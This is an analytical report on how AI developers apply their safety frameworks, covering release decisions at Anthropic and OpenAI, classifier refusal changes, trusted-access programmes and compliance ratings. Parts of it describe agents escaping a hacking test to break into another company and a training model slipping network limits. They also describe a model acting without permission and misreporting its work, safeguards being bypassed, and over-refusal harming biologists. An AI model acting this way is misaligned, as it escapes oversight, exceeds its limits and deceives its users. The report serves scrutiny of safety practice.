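Anthropic has since said that it has met the research threshold. It made this determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to a stock market filing of 10 November quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes, or expects, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

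METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low at the time. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

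A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the threshold. Under version 3.4, it doesn't count as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic declared the revised threshold met four months later, so although redefining a limit while approaching it invites suspicion, the revision didn't let the company avoid the question for long.

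So far, meeting the threshold has not led to an announced pause. Anthropic's plans for this stage include keeping central logs of all critical AI development, using AI to check those logs for security threats, doing ambitious security research, and systematically testing how its models behave. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on highly capable models if it removes important information from the public version. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

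Anthropic's old policy would have been stricter. From March 2025, it treated a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a threshold that required its own safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate ones. Under the current appendix, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its competitors were careful. It would struggle to show a clear lead over OpenAI and Google.

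### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its rating was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if its rating was high or lower.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, rates capabilities instead. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. Internal advisers review the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject their advice.

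OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the adjustment also must not increase overall risk.

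This clause is easier to monitor than Anthropic's appendix because OpenAI has to announce when it is using it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether overall risk has increased. It could reason that customers who want dangerous help will go to the careless rival, as some DNA companies reasoned when they shipped legal orders without asking questions.

Other parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a forum for AI safety researchers, says that the framework requires too little assurance to be much of a commitment, and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but doesn't replace it.

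In its first framework, from May 2024, Google said it would put deployment or development on hold or introduce additional protocols if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. The second option meant Google had not strictly promised to pause. Its current framework also lets it consider rivals' lack of safeguards.

Meta's framework of February 2025 made a firmer-sounding promise to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk, and not to release one that posed a high risk, until Meta had reduced the risk enough. But it counted only disasters that the model would "uniquely enable". If people could already cause the same disaster with a competitor's model, Meta's would not reach the threshold. This wording can therefore loosen Meta's restrictions much as OpenAI's clause on competitors does, without requiring Meta to announce anything.

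### Three models that developers held back

Anthropic had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then it offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin cited the company's withdrawn pause commitment among his complaints about it. In a long reply to Calvin in October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay and listed decisions that had cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the reply.

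Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead, but had given many companies time to secure their systems. Amodei has an interest in this account, and he gave no figure for lost sales. thezvi accepts that the decisions on the list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

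The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. The appendix on competitors didn't seem to apply either, because Anthropic didn't think that even a later Mythos model had crossed the research threshold. The company therefore seems to have decided case by case. Its judgment protected people in an area the policy had left out, but releasing Mythos in February would not have broken a commitment to pause.

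Mythos also exposed a gap in what Anthropic had to report. Staff could use the model internally from 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 and its first risk report. A commenter in *joanv's Shortform*, a forum thread, asked whether the report should have covered Mythos. That depends on what Anthropic knew that day, because version 3.0 required coverage of internal models only once the company had determined they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Since July, a report has only had to cover models in use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so Anthropic can leave a model introduced on publication day for a later report or a separate update.

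OpenAI's handling of its unreleased model Astra is a better example of a published rule being applied. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which is consistent with its framework's rule on safeguards during development.

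OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

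But the framework was not the only cause. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some research immediately afterwards, before it announced its concerns about Astra. Such an embarrassing accident might have led to a pause even without a published rule. The framework did, however, give OpenAI a reason to impose extra safeguards on Astra, which had played no part in the accident.

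The rule delayed Astra by weeks rather than months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), only businesses got access at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on hacking would also prevent some legitimate security work.

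OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a difficult task, but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

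*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing "a trade-off" in safety and alignment work. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there because the user doesn't want the agent to go further.

OpenAI does not seem to have based its September decision about GPT-6.1 on a published threshold. The framework's capability levels measure what a model can do, such as hacking, but OpenAI objected to how GPT-6.1 behaved. In August the company had said it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and would extend the framework, but the public accounts of the September decision mention only a "bar" and give no pass mark. OpenAI seems to have judged the model against an internal standard, and outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

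A recent accident may have made OpenAI more cautious. On 20 September, a different model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, the company had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and some other work with its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

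OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1, and the news came out the day before its developer conference. But the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Safety and sales therefore conflicted less than they did over Mythos, where security firms would have paid for the feature that worried Anthropic. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are still slowing releases.

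### A proposal for shared limits

If competition deters developers from pausing, they could agree to slow down together. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies set shared limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

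OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability improves to one in five. Developers already calculate this figure during training, so they could compare models without first agreeing on a long list of tests, as long as they used the same text and counted words the same way.

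Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous model.

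Even with a better measure, an agreement could fail if some developers refused to join. The 1939 plan to withhold fission papers collapsed because one French group refused to take part, and AI has more competitors, including Chinese companies only months behind the leaders. A partial agreement could still make Anthropic's remaining promise more useful. If developers had to show each other that their safeguards were adequate, Anthropic could more easily find out whether its competitors were careful. If they were, its appendix would oblige it to match them or wait.

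## What happens to refusals in biology and hacking when customers complain?

In June 2026 Anthropic released one Mythos-class model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that pass risky requests about biology and hacking to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted customers, lacks some of those safeguards. Customers complained about Fable's classifiers within hours, and Anthropic narrowed them in August and September. The public still can't use the model for the most dangerous work, but vetted customers can now pay to use it for some of that work.

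### Biology requests

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a request was blocked in Anthropic's apps, users got a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as unable to complete the high-risk requests. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

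Anthropic gave its reasons in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both versions. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-funded groups if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to block so much. It says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. With a crude one, it could start selling Fable immediately to programmers and office workers, who rarely ask about biology. Strict blocking at launch served both safety and sales, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic puts safety first.

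The refusals affected biologists and doctors most. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that ordinary cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Some users suspected that the system also used their earlier conversations, and Anthropic did not fully explain how it worked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and the blocking became a running joke. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

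Anthropic had said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, including the many who never ask about biology, so a biologist could still get a fallback on nearly every question.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, help with biology coursework, and do more for doctors and nurses.

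Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless. The company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

By then, however, Anthropic had a stronger fallback for biology, because Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, had replaced Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable in those areas. A virologist whose question Fable passed to the fallback in August therefore probably got a better answer than in June, although the topic was still on the blocked list. With a fallback, users lose only the difference in ability between the two models,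 and that difference can shrink without any change to the classifier.

### Fewer fallbacks and missed dangers

A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the product blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Raising the threshold lets more requests through, both harmless and dangerous. Retraining the classifier to distinguish the two better can reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks without letting additional dangerous requests through.

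Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | At launch | Retrained classifier | Old classifier, looser threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous requests caught | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Harmless requests rerouted | 89,901 | 13,401 | 13,440 |
| Total fallbacks | 90,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
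| Fall in fallbacks | – | 85% | 85% |

Both changes cut fallbacks by 85 percent, but with the looser threshold the classifier misses 40 dangerous requests instead of one. Dangerous requests are so rare that these misses barely affect the total. Even if the launch classifier had missed all 100, total fallbacks would have been only about 0.1 percent lower.

The difference grows if people keep trying. Suppose someone words a dangerous request in five ways, and each version has the same independent chance of getting through. They would get at least one answer about 5 percent of the time with the retrained classifier and about 92 percent with the looser threshold.

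A developer might still reasonably choose the looser threshold for some topics. In this example, it avoids refusing almost 2,000 harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it lets through. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a defaced website, but not if answering the dangerous request brings someone closer to a pandemic virus.

Anthropic describes its August change as retraining, which would make the middle column the better comparison. It says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rate for either version, no total number of fallbacks, and no figures on how well the new version resists jailbreaks. Publishing a single miss rate for each version probably wouldn't help attackers find weak spots, though a detailed breakdown might.

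Anthropic has also described the 85 percent figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, applies it to how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The later description doesn't cover dangerous requests, so readers can't use it to check whether the classifier still catches them.

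### Hacking requests

Anthropic said its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 produced 60 percent fewer false positives. In the same announcement, it said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. These figures measure different things, because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

Anthropic added that the improvement came partly from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards restricted. It is still not allowed to write exploits, the code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. Requests for exploits go to Opus models, as do requests for penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences) and for searching compiled programs for flaws without the source code.

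This makes the 60 percent drop hard to interpret. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones 40 times. If 45 of the 60 avoided interventions involved requests to look for flaws, greater accuracy would explain only the other 15. Anthropic did not publish the actual split. A company that permits something it used to block can call the old blocks false positives, even though it has loosened a restriction as well as corrected mistakes.

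The loosening may be sensible, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, but it came quickly. According to DIGIT, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find vulnerabilities, which led to a US export directive in June. Anthropic said at the time that other available models could find the same flaw. If so, the restriction was driving away customers while stopping few attackers. Google and OpenAI use similar reasoning about rivals in their safety frameworks.

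There is some direct evidence that the safeguards hurt sales. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents the September release, which also brought lower prices and new privacy terms, as an effort to keep customers. Anthropic was widely expected to file for a stock market listing that month.

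But Perla gave no figures, and Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would reduce false positives over time. Complaints may therefore have affected the speed of the changes more than their direction. They did not lead Anthropic to make exploit writing or virology available to the public.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic reversed another safeguard much faster. According to a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card, Anthropic would deliberately make Fable less effective at helping with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would not tell users that the help was limited. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

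Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also restrain the people most willing to break those terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research, so the limit would widen its lead over everyone else.

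The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card, and these requests now openly fall back to an Opus model. Anthropic dropped the concealment within two days but kept the restriction.

A loss of trust probably explains the speed, since too few requests were affected for lost sales on them to explain it. A customer who knows that a model sometimes gives weakened answers without notice has reason to doubt any disappointing answer, including answers to requests that Anthropic never meant to limit.

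The surviving restriction is poor evidence that Anthropic resists commercial pressure, because refusing to help competitors build AI models serves its business interests whether or not it improves safety.

### Selling blocked capabilities to vetted customers

Refusing to write exploits turns away penetration testing firms. To win them back, Anthropic sells them Mythos through a trusted access programme rather than relaxing Fable's public classifier for everyone.

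Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, sets out three tiers of access. The programme previously had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but it now also covers Mythos.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit |
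| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms, organisations' own attack teams | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids or flight software | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

Individuals can get only Defense Access. They must show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect a decision in about two days. A penetration testing firm needs stronger evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a security flaw. A small firm without these can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two testers with suitable certificates, and can show recent work or a client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications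 for Specialized Access together.

A criminal might pass the checks, but could also steal an approved customer's login. Organisations in the upper two tiers must therefore confirm that they check their staff's backgrounds, control the devices they use, and have logins that resist phishing. Anthropic normally keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Approved firms must not let their own clients send prompts to the model.

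Every tier still forbids some requests, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data or devices, and anything with a stated malicious purpose. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards on, so a security firm can't use it to ask about biological viruses.

Scientists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to research and drug development, and keeps the other safeguards on. On 1 September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants but had not opened general applications, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. By late November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

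OpenAI also gives verified security workers more freedom than ordinary users, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In biology, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security before admitting them. An independent biologist without an institution therefore has no obvious way to get this access, although an independent security researcher can apply to Anthropic's lowest cyber tier.

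Trusted access makes a public restriction easier to keep, because the customers with the best reason to want an exception can apply for one. It also makes it harder to see if the restriction is gradually weakened. If Anthropic began to accept weaker evidence from applicants, Fable would still refuse to write exploits and the usage policy would stay the same. Anthropic publishes what evidence it asks for, which helps outsiders, but they can't see how strictly its staff judge that evidence.

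### The cost to medicine

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist's June guest post for Cremieux, argues that Anthropic's limits and warnings could hold back treatments that would save millions of lives. The biologist writes that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new tool should first prove that it is unusually dangerous. Anthropic publishes its scores on tests of biological risk but not the test material, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests measure real danger.

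The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had released, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The biologist had checked only some of the questions and acknowledged that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. The errors are a fair reason to want outside scrutiny of the unpublished tests, but they don't show that those tests are wrong.

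The post also argues that intelligence alone can't speed up biology very much, because researchers still have to run slow experiments. That would make the models less dangerous, since someone building a weapon needs experiments too. But their refusals would also do less harm to medicine.

The loss from the safeguards seems to depend heavily on the kind of science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks done on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The safeguards evidently make little difference for most such tasks. They matter more for designing molecules, because Fable passes that work to a weaker model. When Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, nearly half attached to their targets as intended, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Many drugs start from proteins like these.

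Anthropic's own scientists could use its models for biology research without waiting for an access programme. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports the company's results with Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that its most capable model was blocking life science research at the time. The company has also built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans early-stage work on drugs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. For some months the limits gave Anthropic's own research an advantage, though nothing suggests that the company designed them for that purpose.

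Anthropic's best reply is the misuse report it published in September. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises the report's five cases of risky biological research between late 2025 and mid-2026. In May 2026, a user connected with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Other cases involved bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxic peptides from venom.

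The cases show that people with worrying projects ask for help, and that their requests look like ordinary science. They are weaker evidence that these people were trying to build weapons. Anthropic said that intent was hard to establish, and it withheld the researchers' names partly because exposure might harm legitimate work. The cases also can't show how much Claude would have contributed.

When Claude refused the chikungunya request, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a connection's origin. Customers who wanted synthetic DNA could likewise turn to a less careful supplier. Anthropic's refusal protects people only while the alternatives are clearly worse, and the anonymous biologist expects Chinese models to close that gap in under a year. The delay could still be useful if governments and laboratories use it to prepare. But patients waiting for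 a drug also face that delay, unless the scientists working on it get into an access programme.

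## Do developers do what their published policies say?

Anthropic published too little about its new biology classifier for outsiders to check whether it still catches dangerous requests. People who compare other promises with conduct also lack the information they need, so most of them grade what companies disclose. By that measure the largest developers do best, and nearly all companies do badly on security and outside scrutiny.

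### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), including abilities that help with biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to report which uses of a model are inappropriate. The commitments cover work that supports restrictions but don't require companies to make their models refuse anything, so a company could keep them all and still sell a model that answers dangerous questions.

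*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

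OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose technical reports are partly meant to help companies meet such commitments.

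Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief could run a stolen model without its classifiers. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two points out of three. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section as 22.9 percent. The 17 percent figure must be right, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had two points, the average would be only 21 percent.

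Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was the next weakest area, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed their models for every risk the commitment listed. They were also the only ones to document sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All but Apple also published a list of inappropriate uses. Such a list is easy to write and turns away few customers until someone enforces it, so a high score for publishing one is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a restriction starts to cost it money.

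The scores can be too harsh or too generous. A zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons not to describe publicly how they guard their model weights. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop models. But the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did things that undermined it. They also had no baseline, so the scores can't show whether the promise changed what a company did.

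### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, AI companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. They said they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026. Publishing a document is the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and for outsiders to check, so a failure rate of 40 percent is poor.

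The companies that did publish frameworks offer few ways to check whether they follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks and found almost no role for internal auditors. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50 percent, because its framework mentions independent internal audit, though it doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. Anthropic scored 25 percent and Google DeepMind 10 percent. Provisions for outside review were more common but often narrow.

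These scores rate the wording of policies, so a company could score badly and still behave well. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and proposes that outside reviewers check each company against its own text. Anthropic has since added third-party reviews of its procedural compliance.

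### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted this under 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts. They graded the companies against absolute standards, so in principle every company could have got an A. Each expert covered only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

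The table shows the overall results and the grades in the two areas closest to this subject. "Current harms" includes safety tests of released models, privacy, serious incidents and military use.

| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
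| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. But the survey also supplied evidence that the institute couldn't find elsewhere, so refusing to answer could lower a company's grade whatever its conduct. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

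Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters less for findings that anyone can check against a document, and most for the grades on "existential safety", where no company did better than a D+ and a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades.

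One finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. The pledges' texts broadly support this, although Google never strictly promised to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several reviewers objected that developers now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones.

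The institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI halted some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions, like Anthropic's delay of Mythos, show that a developer can weaken its promise and still hold back a model. That may be enough for customers and competitors, but it leaves outsiders with no commitment to hold the company to if it decides differently next time.

The reviewers also compared companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct, and judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Whistleblowing matters for dangerous capabilities because staff are often the only people who could reveal that a company had quietly relaxed a safeguard.

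Testing before release was another weak point. Only OpenAI disclosed when outsiders tested a model relative to the company's own use of it, and it said they finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers also found almost no independent review of developers' safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, which may make them reluctant to publish unwelcome results.

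### What the models refuse

The index draws on several public sets of test questions to assess whether models refuse dangerous requests. One from Stanford covers categories of risk taken from government regulations and companies' own policies. Another, from the Center for AI Safety, includes tests of resistance to misuse and of whether a model refuses when it should. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best on these tests overall, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's did much worse than the rest.

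DeepSeek and Mistral both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba does too, and its results were better than the reviewers expected, so open release alone doesn't explain a poor score. Open release has a bigger effect on how much control the developer has afterwards. A company that runs its own model can add a classifier, update it and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't intervene.

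Mistral told Axios that the index penalises openness. It said businesses using its models can add whatever controls their work requires, and that openly available models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a fair argument about who should hold power over AI. But in making it, Mistral also concedes that customers decide which limits apply, so any restriction it published would bind only those who wanted it.

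These overall scores combine dangerous requests with matters such as fairness and honesty, so none of them is a refusal rate for biology or hacking. A model could do well on average while answering the question about a more transmissible virus. The reviewers said that a pass showed only "basic functionality" and that released products had caused serious harm despite good scores. Test results can also go out of date within weeks. Anthropic changed Fable's biology classifier two months after launch, so a refusal rate measured in June would have been wrong by mid-August.

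### Eleven months without biology classifiers

No test of the public product would have revealed the largest known gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and comment on Claude's answers. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), one of the regular assessments its safety framework requires.

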